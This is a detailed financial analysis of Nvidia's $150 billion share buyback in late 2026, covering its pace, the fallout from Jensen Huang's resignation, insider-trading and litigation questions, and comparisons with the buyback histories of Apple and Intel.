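Nvidia kept buying its own shares after the September announcement, but at little more than half the pace needed to meet its timetable. The remaining authorization fell from about $235 billion on September 28 to $227.3 billion on October 25, according to results Nvidia published in November. It therefore spent about $7.7 billion in those four weeks.

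| Period | Authorization spent | Weeks | Spending per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27 to July 26, 2026 | $19.5 billion | 13 | $1.5 billion |
| July 27 to September 27, 2026 | $14.0 billion | 9 | $1.6 billion |
| September 28 to October 25, 2026 | $7.7 billion | 4 | $1.9 billion |
| Needed from October 26, 2026 to January 30, 2028 | $227.3 billion | 66 | $3.4 billion |

Nvidia gave the September total only to the nearest billion dollars, so the four-week figure could be off by about half a billion. Even with that error, the pace of buying clearly rose only a little.

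Nvidia used about $21.7 billion of its authorization over the whole October quarter. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, a company record, including about $6.0 billion in dividends paid on October 1. The remaining $22.1 billion is slightly more than the authorization used, probably because of rounding and because Nvidia pays for shares shortly after buying them.

At the September 28 price of $229.25, $21.7 billion would buy 95 million shares, or 0.4% of the company. In the July quarter, Nvidia bought 94 million shares at an average of $209 each. If its average price in the October quarter was close to the September 28 price, it spent 11% more than in the July quarter for about the same number of shares. Of the shares it bought in the July quarter, 79% reduced the share count, a slightly higher percentage than in the quarter before, and the rest offset new shares for employees.

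### The pace still needed

To finish by January 30, 2028, Nvidia has to spend an average of $44.8 billion every 13 weeks, about twice what it spent in the October quarter. If it stays at the pace of the four weeks after the announcement, it will spend another $127 billion by that date and leave $100 billion unused.

Four weeks is a short period to judge by, since Nvidia's buying has always been uneven. But the longer Nvidia waits to speed up, the harder the task becomes. The figures in the table are based on Nvidia spending $1.9 billion a week until then.

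| When Nvidia speeds up | Spending then needed per 13 weeks |
|---|---|
| Late October 2026 | $45 billion |
| Start of fiscal 2028 (February 2027) | $50 billion |
| Middle of fiscal 2028 (August 2027) | $75 billion |

If Nvidia meets its own sales forecasts, its free cash flow should average about $63 billion every 13 weeks over this period. It could therefore delay purchases until February without much trouble, but if it waited until August, it would have to draw on savings or borrow to catch up.

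Nvidia may plan to buy more as more cash comes in, rather than at an even pace, because it expects its revenue to keep growing. If it spends the same fraction of revenue throughout, it will need to spend 26% of the $871 billion in revenue it has forecast for the 15 months to January 2028, compared with 19% in the October quarter. That would mean about $34 billion of buybacks in the January quarter and $48 billion in an average quarter of fiscal 2028. When the January quarter's results come out early in 2027, spending of $34 billion or more would fit the timetable, while $27 billion would mean that Nvidia hadn't sped up.

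Nvidia is still collecting cash more slowly than it records sales. Customers owed it $81 billion at the end of October, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of company filings. That was $18 billion more than in July. Inventory rose by $8 billion to $39.7 billion. Together these increases tied up $26 billion, more than Nvidia spent on buybacks that quarter.

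The September increase does not expire, so Nvidia could keep buying shares into fiscal 2029 if it misses the January 2028 date.

Nvidia's figures support reading the "$150 billion" program in late-November news reports as the September increase. The company had $99.0 billion left in July, and

99.0 + 150 − 21.7 = $227.3 billion

which is exactly the amount it reported for October 25. A second increase before that date would have brought the total to about $377 billion. Nvidia's November 17 release also dates the $150 billion decision to September. The arithmetic can't rule out another vote in the last days of November, but a repeated story is much more likely than a second record increase within two months.

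### Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board announced on November 12 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, president and director. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) describes the preceding days. On November 8 the board said it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive who had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that uses Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly believe the executive is a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. On November 11 *The New York Times* reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him.

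Board chair Harvey Jones said Huang resigned voluntarily after disclosing personal conduct inconsistent with company standards. *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Huang said on November 17 he would be "honored" to return. Hours later, Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. An independent investigation continues, and a recruitment firm is looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

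Colette Kress became interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer. She has been at Nvidia since 2013 and was chief financial officer when the board approved the $150 billion, so the executive most directly responsible for the buyback has not changed. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* ("Nvidia's earnings call", 2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the November 17 call, reports that Nvidia still planned to use the remaining $227 billion by the end of fiscal 2028. Kress and Jones both said that the company's commitment to shareholders had not changed.

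This is reasonably good evidence that the plan survived Huang's departure, though the plan doesn't bind his permanent successor. A new chief executive might prefer to spend the money on acquisitions, and the directors could agree to slow the buyback without breaking any contract. Huang's June pledge to return at least half of free cash flow is less secure. It matters little while Nvidia is trying to return more than that, but after January 2028 the company will have to decide whether to keep it.

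The scandal could also affect the buyback by reducing sales. One company that assembles Nvidia systems told Martin that a "very conservative" customer had put off a purchase until the investigation was over. That is only one customer, and Kress raised her sales forecast for fiscal 2028 on November 17, though the forecast can't account for anything investigators find later.

Export controls are a greater danger to the business than Huang's private life. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's earnings boom meets a governance test*, describes unanswered questions about whether advanced Nvidia chips supplied through Megaspeed ended up in China. US rules have let some data centers outside China rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, which is different from shipping them restricted chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies in restricted countries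 from using remote access to get around export controls. The next day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export compliance.

Nvidia's direct sales to China are now too small to affect the buyback much. Kress said that licensed sales there of Hopper chips, an older data center generation, came to $2.4 billion in the October quarter, about 2% of revenue, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. At Nvidia's usual margin and tax rate, losing those sales cuts profit by about $1.5 billion a quarter. Penalties, or tighter limits on the overseas data centers that buy its newest chips, could cost far more.

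### What a lower share price changes

Nvidia's shares rose by about 4% in overnight trading after the November 17 results, according to Estrada. At around $200 a share, a 4% rise adds about $190 billion to the company's market value, not far below the remaining authorization. Investors learned about the October quarter, the higher forecast and the decision not to bring Huang back on the same evening, so the rise doesn't show how they viewed any one of these.

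The shares were presumably still below their late-September price of $229.25. The analyst Dan Ives, who recommends them, kept his price target at $225 after the results, and analysts usually set targets above the current price for stocks they recommend.

The next table shows what the remaining $227.3 billion would buy at several prices. The last column shows the paper loss on the October quarter's purchases, assuming Nvidia paid an average of $229.25. If it paid less on average, the loss would be smaller.

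| Share price | Shares the remaining sum buys | Part of 24.1 billion shares | Paper loss on October-quarter purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $229.25 | 0.99 billion | 4.1% | none |
| $225 | 1.01 billion | 4.2% | $0.4 billion |
| $200 | 1.14 billion | 4.7% | $2.8 billion |
| $175 | 1.30 billion | 5.4% | $5.1 billion |

Nvidia's accounts will never show this loss, because a company that buys its own shares subtracts what it paid from shareholders' equity (assets minus liabilities) and doesn't later adjust the figure to the market price. The loss is still real, since Nvidia could have bought the same shares for less by waiting. At a share price of $200, the loss is about 11 cents for each remaining share.

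At $200 a share, the money Nvidia has left for buybacks would buy 145 million more shares than at $229.25. That difference is more than the company bought in the whole October quarter. The remaining shareholders gain from this only if investors overreacted to the scandal, and not if $200 is a fair share price for Nvidia without Huang.

If the directors increased the buyback because the shares looked cheap, slow buying at a lower price would suggest that they had become less confident, were saving cash or were keeping out of the market for legal reasons.

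### Buying shares while holding bad news

A company that buys back shares is trading with its own shareholders and often knows more than they do. US courts generally apply the same insider trading rule to the company as to its executives, as a federal appeals court explained in *McCormick v. Fund American* (1994). A company with important inside information must publish it before buying back shares, unless it is buying under a trading plan it adopted before it had the information.

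The law calls information "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. Suppose a company's directors think there is a 20% chance that the chief executive will have to leave, and that this would cut the share price by 10%. The expected effect is a 2% fall, or $110 billion at a company worth $5.5 trillion, as Nvidia was in September. The law sets no fixed threshold, so a court would have to decide whether 2% is enough to be material.

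Shareholders who sell lose if the hidden news is good, because the company pays too little for their shares. If the news is bad, the company overpays and its remaining shareholders bear the loss, as when Alder, the hypothetical pump maker, paid $25 for shares worth $20.

Federal law gives the sellers a much clearer remedy. Since *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold shares can sue for damages under the main rule against securities fraud. Someone who kept their shares while the company overpaid can't sue under that rule on their own behalf. The company did buy shares, but it can't easily claim it was deceived if its own managers knew the truth. Its case is stronger if one manager hid the facts from the directors who approved the purchases.

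In early November Nvidia could have had both good and bad news that investors didn't know. The October quarter had ended, but Nvidia wouldn't publish the results until November 17, so its managers knew about strong sales before the public did. Anyone at the company who also knew that damaging news about Huang was coming had negative information too. Legally, the good news doesn't offset the bad, because each could be material on its own. Nvidia could safely have bought shares in those weeks only under instructions it had already given.

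Nvidia reports its purchases by month, so outsiders can't tell from its figures whether it bought before or after a particular day's news. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made companies report their purchases day by day and disclose their own trading plans, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down that December.

The public timeline offers little evidence that Nvidia's directors knowingly overpaid for shares in September or October. They still supported Huang when they announced the investigation on November 8, which suggests they didn't expect to accept his resignation four days later. But Huang was also a director in September, and he knew about his own conduct. Courts often treat what a chief executive knows as known to the company, though they make exceptions when the executive was acting against its interests. A challenger would still have to prove that the relevant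 conduct came before the purchases and was material at the time. The board's investigation may establish when the conduct occurred.

### How shareholders can sue

In a class action, investors who bought shares before bad news came out claim that the company misled them into paying too much. They must identify a false or misleading statement, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the fraud rule that covers misleading statements. After a scandal about personal conduct, the obvious statements to cite are the company's published ethics rules. Investors tried this after Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010, following an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim in 2017 because an ethics code expresses what a company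 hopes for and doesn't promise that everyone complies.

A class action based only on Huang's relationships would be difficult under the Hewlett-Packard ruling. Claims about export controls could be stronger, because companies make specific statements about their compliance and sales to China, and investors can compare those statements with what investigators find.

A buyback doesn't fit well into such a case because Nvidia was buying shares at the same prices that the investors in the class say were too high. Their lawyers may still cite the buyback as evidence that the company supported the share price while it hid bad news. The defense can answer that if Nvidia had known its shares would soon fall, it would have had every reason to wait before buying.

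A derivative suit is the more natural way to challenge a buyback. A shareholder brings it on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or executives, and any damages go to the company. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder must normally first ask the board to sue or show that its members are too conflicted to decide fairly. Delaware courts also rarely second-guess directors who were properly informed and acted in good faith, and buying shares that later fall in price isn't in itself a breach of duty.

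Such a suit can succeed when directors ignored a known problem. After Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 that its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, shareholders sued on the bank's behalf. They claimed, among other things, that the bank's leaders had let it buy back shares at inflated prices while they concealed the problem. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2017, and the leaders' insurers eventually paid the bank $240 million to settle it.

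Nvidia and its insurers would pay for a class-action settlement, so long-term shareholders would bear part of the cost. A successful derivative suit would benefit them by bringing money into the company.

The possible damages from the buyback are small by Nvidia's standards. If hidden news had made its shares worth 10% less than it paid throughout the October quarter, Nvidia would have overpaid by 10% of the $21.7 billion it spent, or about $2.2 billion. That is 9 cents for each of its 24.1 billion shares. A 10% fall in the share price from $229.25 would cost a shareholder about $23 a share.

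## Apple's buybacks and the earlier records

Nvidia's $150 billion increase is the largest ever in dollars, even after adjusting for inflation, but it is small relative to the company's market value. The table ranks the largest single increases that US boards have approved. The last column uses market values estimated from share prices around each announcement. The conversion to 2026 dollars assumes that consumer prices rose by 3% in the year to September 2026.

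| Company and date | Dollars of the day | 2026 dollars | Part of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $150 billion | 2.7% |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $117 billion | 4.1% |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $133 billion | 12% |
| Apple, May 2025 | $100 billion | $104 billion | 3.1% |
| Apple, April 2026 | $100 billion | $101 billion | 2.5% |
| Apple, April 2021 | $90 billion | $113 billion | 4.0% |
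| Apple, April 2022 | $90 billion | $104 billion | 3.4% |
| Apple, May 2023 | $90 billion | $99 billion | 3.5% |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | $80 billion | $81 billion | 1.6% |
| Chevron, January 2023 | $75 billion | $84 billion | 22% |
| Apple, April 2019 | $75 billion | $98 billion | 8.1% |
| Alphabet, every April from 2022 to 2025 | $70 billion | $73–81 billion | 3.6–5.3% |

BNN Bloomberg (2024) called Apple's $110 billion buyback the largest ever announced in the US, using records that the research firm Birinyi Associates has kept since 1999. A program from before 1999 is unlikely to have been larger. To match Nvidia's increase after adjusting for inflation, a company in 1999 would have had to approve about $75 billion, an eighth of the value of Microsoft, then the world's most valuable company.

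The top-ten list in MacDailyNews' *Apple’s new $100 billion share buyback is the second-largest in history* (2025) leaves out Apple's 2018 approval and includes $89 billion that Apple spent in fiscal 2022, which was not an approval.

Nvidia's increase is 36% larger than Apple's from 2024 before adjusting for inflation, but only 13% larger than Apple's from 2018 in 2026 dollars. Relative to market value, it is smaller than every other entry in the table except Apple's latest and Nvidia's own from May. To match Apple's 2018 increase on that measure, Nvidia would have had to approve about $660 billion, and to match Chevron's, $1.2 trillion.

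Apple's $110 billion approval exceeded the market value of each of 419 S&P 500 companies in 2024, Rexaline reported for the financial news site Benzinga. That is about 84% of the index, the same proportion as for Nvidia's increase, so the two approvals were about the same size relative to the typical large company.

Free cash flow is a better measure of what a company can afford. Nvidia's $150 billion increase equals 1.2 years of its free cash flow, based on the year to July 2026. Apple's 2018 approval equaled 1.6 years of its free cash flow, and Chevron's approval equaled about two years.

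### Approvals and spending

Apple still holds the record for actual purchases, with $95.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in late September 2024. Nvidia spent about $65 billion in the year to October 2026. If it spends $235 billion in 70 weeks, its yearly rate will be about $175 billion, nearly twice Apple's record.

For now the two companies are returning cash to shareholders at almost the same rate. Apple (2026) reported returning $28 billion in its September quarter. It spent $24.0 billion of that on buybacks, slightly more than Nvidia spent in its October quarter.

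Apple's record gives some reason to expect that Nvidia will finish its buyback. Apple's board approved $705 billion of buybacks between 2018 and 2025, and the company spent $649 billion on buybacks in those fiscal years. Chevron has been much slower. Its $75 billion approval was the largest relative to market value, but its yearly purchases were fairly modest, and it had spent only about half of the total by the end of 2025.

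Nvidia's announcement also came at a quiet time for buybacks, which had fallen by about 50% from July through September 23, according to the Reuters report on KSL. Transport Topics' *Apple, Nvidia Lead Historic Corporate Buyback Wave* reports that a year earlier, US companies had announced $1 trillion of buybacks by August 20, sooner than in any previous year. Twenty large companies accounted for almost half of the planned purchases, according to Sludge (2025). A single decision by Apple or Nvidia can therefore noticeably change the national total.

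### How Apple's program began

Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, preferred to keep the company's cash. Tim Cook succeeded him as chief executive in August 2011, and in March 2012 Apple announced a $10 billion buyback and its first dividend in 17 years. At the time, the company had almost $100 billion in cash and securities. The buyback was meant to offset the shares Apple gave to employees.

Investors soon asked for much more. In February 2013 the hedge fund manager David Einhorn urged Apple to give shareholders a new preferred stock that would pay a fixed dividend. He also won a court order that blocked a vote on a package of charter changes, one of which would have made such stock harder to issue. Two months later, Apple raised its buyback from $10 billion to $60 billion and called it the largest single repurchase authorization in history.

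Carl Icahn, an investor known for pressing companies to change course, disclosed a large stake that August and asked Apple to spend $150 billion on a tender offer. He later reduced the request to $50 billion in a shareholder proposal, which he dropped in February 2014 after Apple said it had bought $14 billion of shares in two weeks. By October 2014 he was demanding $100 billion, according to a headline in Fortune. Apple's board added $30 billion to the buyback in 2014 and $50 billion in 2015, and Icahn sold his shares in 2016.

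The timing suggests the activists made the buyback grow faster. They can't have caused all of it, because Apple had started before either campaigned publicly and did its largest buying after both had left. Apple also never issued the preferred stock Einhorn proposed or made the tender offer Icahn wanted.

### Borrowing while cash sat abroad

Apple had $145 billion in cash and securities in April 2013, but it borrowed $17 billion that month in what was then the largest bond sale by a nonbank company. About $102 billion of the cash belonged to foreign subsidiaries. US law then taxed foreign profits at up to 35% when a company brought them home, with a credit for foreign taxes already paid.

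If Apple had owed the full 35%, it would have had to bring home

17 / (1 − 0.35) = $26.2 billion

to have $17 billion left, and would have paid $9.2 billion in tax. The interest on the bonds was roughly $300 million a year, so the tax would have covered about 30 years of interest. Apple could also keep earning interest on the foreign cash and wait for Congress to lower the tax.

By September 2017 Apple had $269 billion in cash and securities and $116 billion of debt, according to its summary of its returns to shareholders (Apple). About 94% of the cash was abroad.

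That December, Congress imposed a one-time tax of 15.5% on foreign profits that companies held in cash, payable over eight years whether or not they brought the money home. After that, companies could bring home most foreign profits without further federal tax. Apple expected to pay about $38 billion either way, so it no longer had a reason to leave the money abroad.

In early 2018 Apple had $163 billion more cash than debt and announced that it would reduce the difference to about zero over time, a policy it called "net cash neutral". It approved its $100 billion buyback in May. Its spending on buybacks more than doubled in one year, from $32.9 billion to $73.1 billion.

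Apple had enough savings to pay for the entire buyback it approved in 2018. But Nvidia's cash and debt securities exceeded its debt by only about $23 billion in July 2026, a tenth of what it plans to spend.

### Apple's purchases year by year

The next table combines figures from Apple's summary, its annual reports and, for fiscal 2026, *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026). The table adjusts share counts for Apple's 2014 and 2020 stock splits. Net cash is cash and securities minus debt.

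| Fiscal year | Spent on buybacks | Shares at year-end | Net cash at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | none | 26.30 billion | $121 billion |
| 2013 | $22.9 billion | 25.18 billion | $130 billion |
| 2014 | $45.0 billion | 23.46 billion | $120 billion |
| 2015 | $35.3 billion | 22.32 billion | $141 billion |
| 2016 | $29.7 billion | 21.34 billion | $151 billion |
| 2017 | $32.9 billion | 20.50 billion | $153 billion |
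| 2018 | $73.1 billion | 19.02 billion | $123 billion |
| 2019 | $67.1 billion | 17.77 billion | $98 billion |
| 2020 | $72.5 billion | 16.98 billion | $79 billion |
| 2021 | $85.5 billion | 16.43 billion | $66 billion |
| 2022 | $90.2 billion | 15.94 billion | $49 billion |
| 2023 | $76.6 billion | 15.55 billion | $51 billion |
| 2024 | $95.0 billion | 15.12 billion | $50 billion |
| 2025 | $89.3 billion | 14.77 billion | $34 billion |
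| 2026 | $86.4 billion | 14.53 billion | $57 billion |

Apple has spent about $902 billion on buybacks, and its share count has fallen by 45%. Nvidia's share count was almost the same in January 2026 as in January 2020. Nvidia would have to spend about $2.5 trillion to reduce its count by 45% at September's share price.

Apple paid for its buybacks and dividends mostly with cash its business was generating at the time. Between September 2017 and September 2025, it spent $805 billion on buybacks, dividends and taxes on employees' shares, while its net cash fell by $119 billion. Savings therefore covered about 15% of the total.

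Apple's early buybacks reduced its share count far more per dollar. Through fiscal 2019 it spent $306 billion and its share count fell by 8.5 billion, which works out to about $36 per share of reduction. Since then it has spent almost twice as much, $596 billion, but the count has fallen by only 3.2 billion, or $184 per share. The shares had become much more expensive because profits grew and investors paid a higher multiple of them.

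The program has recently become less predictable. Apple bought only $11 billion of shares in the March quarter of 2026 (Dolphin Research, *AAPL (Trans)*, 2026), down from $25.0 billion the quarter before. On April 30 it dropped the net cash neutral target. The same day, its board approved another $100 billion of buybacks and raised the dividend by 4% (Apple, 2026). In *Apple results analysis*, Snell (2026) guesses that Apple wants room for AI investment, an acquisition or long-term deals for scarce components. Purchases recovered to $25.9 billion in the June quarter.

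In fiscal 2026 Apple spent about $102 billion on buybacks and dividends, or 75% of its record free cash flow of $136 billion. In fiscal 2025 it had returned more than its free cash flow. So even Apple, the most regular buyer of its own shares, has slowed down when it wanted flexibility, without canceling anything or missing a published date. Doing the same would be slightly harder for Nvidia because it has named a date, January 2028.

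### Fewer shares or more profit

Apple's earnings per share rose from $1.58 in fiscal 2012 to $8.98 in fiscal 2026. Its profit rose from $41.7 billion to $132.2 billion. Dividing the growth in earnings per share by the growth in profit gives the part due to fewer shares:

Earnings per share: 8.98 / 1.58 = 5.7

Profit: 132.2 / 41.7 = 3.2

Fewer shares: 5.7 / 3.2 = 1.8

With the same profit and a level share count, earnings per share would have been about $5.00. Profit grew by 8.6% a year, and the falling share count added 4.3% a year to earnings per share. About two-thirds of the compound growth came from profit and one-third from fewer shares.

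This calculation overstates the effect of the buybacks, because Apple would have earned a return on the $902 billion if it had kept the money. At 2% after tax, it would have earned another $18 billion in fiscal 2026, and earnings per share on the old share count would have been $5.67. At that rate, buybacks raised earnings per share by 58% rather than 80%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because Apple issued shares to employees throughout the period, which would have increased its share count without buybacks.

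Buybacks now add much less to Apple's earnings per share than they once did. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that profit for the nine months to June 2026 rose by 20.0% from a year earlier while the average share count fell by 2.0%, so earnings per share rose by 22.4%. Apple spends close to $90 billion a year on buybacks, but this adds only about two percentage points to growth in earnings per share because the amount is small relative to the company's value of around $4 trillion.

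Nvidia's $235 billion would buy about 4% of its shares over 16 months. That is more like Apple's current program than its earlier one, which reduced Apple's share count by about 5% a year until 2019.

### Did buybacks raise Apple's multiple?

Some analysts hope that steady cash returns to shareholders will lead investors to pay more for each dollar of Nvidia's earnings, as they came to do for Apple's. The Next Web credits Cook's policy with broadening Apple's investor base and raising the company's value from $348 billion to $4 trillion.

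The rise in the earnings multiple contributed more to the increase in Apple's share price than either profit growth or the reduction in the share count. In April 2013, before the first large increase in the buyback, a share cost $14.50 after adjusting for splits. By late April 2026 it cost about $270, or 19 times as much. Over that period, profit roughly tripled, the reduction in the share count multiplied earnings per share by another 1.8, and the multiple grew by a factor of 3.4.

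But the multiple rose at the wrong time for buybacks to be the main cause. The table compares the share price with earnings per share over the previous four quarters.

| Date | Share price | Multiple of past earnings | Total spent on buybacks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | $14.50 | 10 | $2 billion |
| May 2016 | $22.60 | 10 | $117 billion |
| January 2019 | $35.50 | 12 | $247 billion |
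| September 2020 | $116 | 35 | $379 billion |
| April 2026 | about $270 | 33 | $852 billion |

Apple's first $247 billion of buybacks barely changed its multiple, and its most recent $473 billion didn't raise it. Almost all of the increase in the multiple came in the 21 months between January 2019 and September 2020, when Apple was buying back shares at about the same rate as before. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 2.6% to 0.7% in that period, which made investors willing to pay more for companies with dependable profits. Other large technology companies also became more expensive.

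Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI has cited Apple's payouts in 2016 and 2017 as the precedent for Nvidia. Apple's multiple rose from about 10 in May 2016 to 17 in September 2017. But Apple spent less on buybacks in each of those fiscal years than in 2014 or 2015, so larger payouts can't explain the rise.

Distributing cash can raise a company's multiple if investors expect it to waste the money or pay heavy tax on it. Suppose that in 2013 investors valued each dollar of Apple's $145 billion at 70 cents. The discount would have been about $44 billion, or 1.1 times yearly profit, so removing it would have raised the multiple from 10 to 11. Even if investors had considered the cash worthless, valuing it in full would have raised the multiple only to about 13.

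Apple's business also shifted toward services, such as app sales, cloud storage and subscriptions. Services brought in $123 billion in fiscal 2026, about 26% of revenue, compared with 8% in fiscal 2012. In the nine months to June 2026, Apple kept 76% of services revenue after direct costs, compared with 40% of product revenue, and services supplied 39% of gross profit. Evans reports more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions. Many subscribers pay every month, and they tend to replace an old iPhone with a new one. Investors who had feared that Apple would lose its customers to cheaper phones therefore had good reason to reconsider.

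Buybacks may still have contributed indirectly. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway first disclosed owning Apple shares in May 2016, when the multiple was at its low, and became one of Apple's largest shareholders. Buffett praised the buybacks for increasing Berkshire's stake in Apple at no cost to Berkshire. His purchases probably reassured other investors. But he also described Apple as a consumer business with unusually loyal customers, and he is unlikely to have bought it for the buybacks alone.

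Large buybacks can also be a bad sign. When Apple approved its $110 billion buyback in 2024, Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told BNN Bloomberg that the company might be admitting it was becoming a "value stock" and no longer needed the cash to expand. Investors usually pay lower multiples for such companies. IBM spent more than $100 billion on its own shares between 2000 and 2014, and its multiple fell from over 25 to about 10 as its sales stagnated.

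### Could Nvidia's multiple follow?

Nvidia's own recent history counts against the idea, because its forward multiple has fallen despite about $145 billion of buybacks since the start of fiscal 2024.

On September 28 Nvidia was worth about 29 times the $193 billion it had earned over the previous four quarters, not far below Apple's multiple of 33 in April. Nvidia's forward multiple was only 16.5 because analysts expected profit to grow by about 74%, and investors weren't willing to pay 29 times earnings for the expected growth. To raise the forward multiple, Nvidia mainly has to persuade them that next year's profit will last.

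A larger payout can do only a little to return Nvidia's forward multiple to its 15-year average. Suppose investors value each dollar Nvidia pays out at a dollar and each dollar it keeps at 80 cents, because they fear it will invest some of the money badly. If Nvidia pays out half of its profit, each dollar of profit is worth 90 cents to them. If it pays out 80%, each dollar is worth 96 cents. That 6.7% increase would lift the forward multiple from 16.5 to 17.6, but returning to the average of 30 would take an 82% increase. Even if investors considered the cash Nvidia keeps worthless, the higher payout would raise the multiple only to 26.

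Nvidia's customers make it harder to show that its profits will last. Apple sells to hundreds of millions of people, who don't all stop buying at once, and its largest drop in yearly revenue since 2012 was 8%. Nvidia's revenue fell 28% in two quarters of 2022, when demand for its gaming chips dropped. Hyperscalers now buy roughly half of its data center chips, and any one of them can postpone billions of dollars of orders.

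AI spending also affects Apple's and Nvidia's buybacks differently. Apple planned only about $14 billion of capital spending for 2026, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion, according to Interactive Brokers. Apple's lower spending leaves it with cash for buybacks, while Nvidia's buyback cash comes largely from what the other four companies spend. Alphabet has already stopped its own buybacks while it builds data centers.

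If AI services become as habitual and profitable as phones, hyperscalers will keep replacing old chips, and Nvidia's sales could become much steadier. A few years of stable profit after the current expansion would be far better evidence of this than buybacks. Apple's multiple stayed low for six years while it was buying back shares.

Those six years benefited patient shareholders because Apple retired almost a third of its shares before they became expensive. Nvidia's long-term shareholders would likewise do best if its earnings multiple rose after the company had finished buying. The money Nvidia had left in October would buy about 4% of the company at September's price, but only 2.3% at 30 times the same expected earnings.

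## Intel's buybacks and the dispute over investment

Critics of buybacks in the chip industry often point to Intel, which spent $152 billion on its own shares, fell behind in manufacturing and then had to sell new shares cheaply. Intel designs personal computer and server processors and, unlike Nvidia, makes most of them in its own factories. An article in the Israeli business publication CTech cites Intel and the aircraft maker Boeing as warnings to technology companies.

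### What Intel spent

This table groups the quarterly figures in Intel's *Dividends and Buybacks*.

| Period | Spent on buybacks | Shares bought | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | $22.2 billion | 1.40 billion | $16 |
| 2001–2010 | $47.8 billion | 2.03 billion | $24 |
| 2011–2015 | $34.9 billion | 1.36 billion | $26 |
| 2016–2017 | $6.2 billion | 0.18 billion | $34 |
| 2018–March 2021 | $40.9 billion | 0.80 billion | $51 |

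Intel was also investing heavily. The economists Lazonick and Hopkins took the next figures from Intel's annual filings for their paper *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication*. Their buyback total for 2011–2015 is about $1 billion higher than Intel's.

| | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $53 billion | $66 billion | 25% |
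| Plant and equipment | $50 billion | $67 billion | 34% |
| Buybacks | $36 billion | $45 billion | 25% |
| Dividends | $22 billion | $27 billion | 23% |

These figures contradict the claim in ScheerPost's *America Needs Intel Economically and Politically But Is It Too Late* (2024) that Intel cut research and neglected its factories. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that Intel increased buybacks while its research spending stayed flat. Research spending was about $13.5 billion a year from 2018 through 2020 and fell from 19.1% to 17.4% of revenue, according to the copy of Intel's filing on CapEdge. Yearly buybacks rose from $3.6 billion in 2017 to $14.1 billion in 2020.

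### The last purchases and the return to selling shares

In October 2019 Intel announced plans for $20 billion of buybacks. It paused them in the spring of 2020, then arranged a $10 billion accelerated repurchase in August, a few weeks after admitting that its next manufacturing process was late. Bob Swan, then chief executive, said the shares were trading "well below our intrinsic valuation", according to Intel (2020). Intel paid an average of $49 a share, about ten times its earnings per share for that year. The low multiple turned out to be a sign of weaker future profits, and some analysts interpreted Nvidia's low multiple in September 2026 the same way.

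Intel spent the last $2.4 billion of the plan in early 2021, including $1.5 billion under a new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger. Those purchases completed a plan that Gelsinger had inherited, though Lazonick and Hopkins cite them as evidence of an "addiction". In May 2021, Gelsinger said Intel would focus much less on buybacks. The company bought back no more shares through the end of 2025, when it still had $7.24 billion of unused authorization.

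Gelsinger instead spent about $25 billion a year on factories and equipment from 2022 through 2024, while sales were falling. Free cash flow over those three years totaled roughly minus $40 billion, similar in size to Intel's buybacks from 2018 to 2021. Intel cut its dividend by about two-thirds in 2023 and suspended it in late 2024. In 2025 it agreed to sell new shares to three large investors.

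| Buyer | Shares | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 433 million | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment company | 87 million | $23.00 | $2.0 billion |
| Nvidia | 215 million | $23.28 | $5.0 billion |

Intel sold 735 million shares at an average of $21.59, a few years after buying slightly more shares at an average of $51. Buying and reselling those 735 million shares cost it about $22 billion.

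The government paid for its roughly 10% stake in Intel with grants it had already awarded the company, so Intel in effect gave up shares for money it had expected to get without them. Papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that the government told Intel the stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

Intel's share price has since swung so widely that whether the buybacks look good or bad depends on the date. The price was about $18 around August 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Intel's Glorious Past and Current Funeral* (2025). Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's shares at $61 billion at the record close in June 2026 and $24 billion on November 6, which works out to $141 and $55 a share. The shares that Intel bought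 for $40.9 billion from 2018 to 2021 would have been worth $14 billion, $113 billion and $44 billion on those three dates. But Intel needed cash before the price recovered, so it had to sell shares at a low price.

Nvidia gained from that low price. Its $5 billion stake was worth $30 billion by June 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia's $5 Billion Intel Bet Was Worth $30 Billion by June*. At the November 6 price, the same shares were worth about $12 billion.

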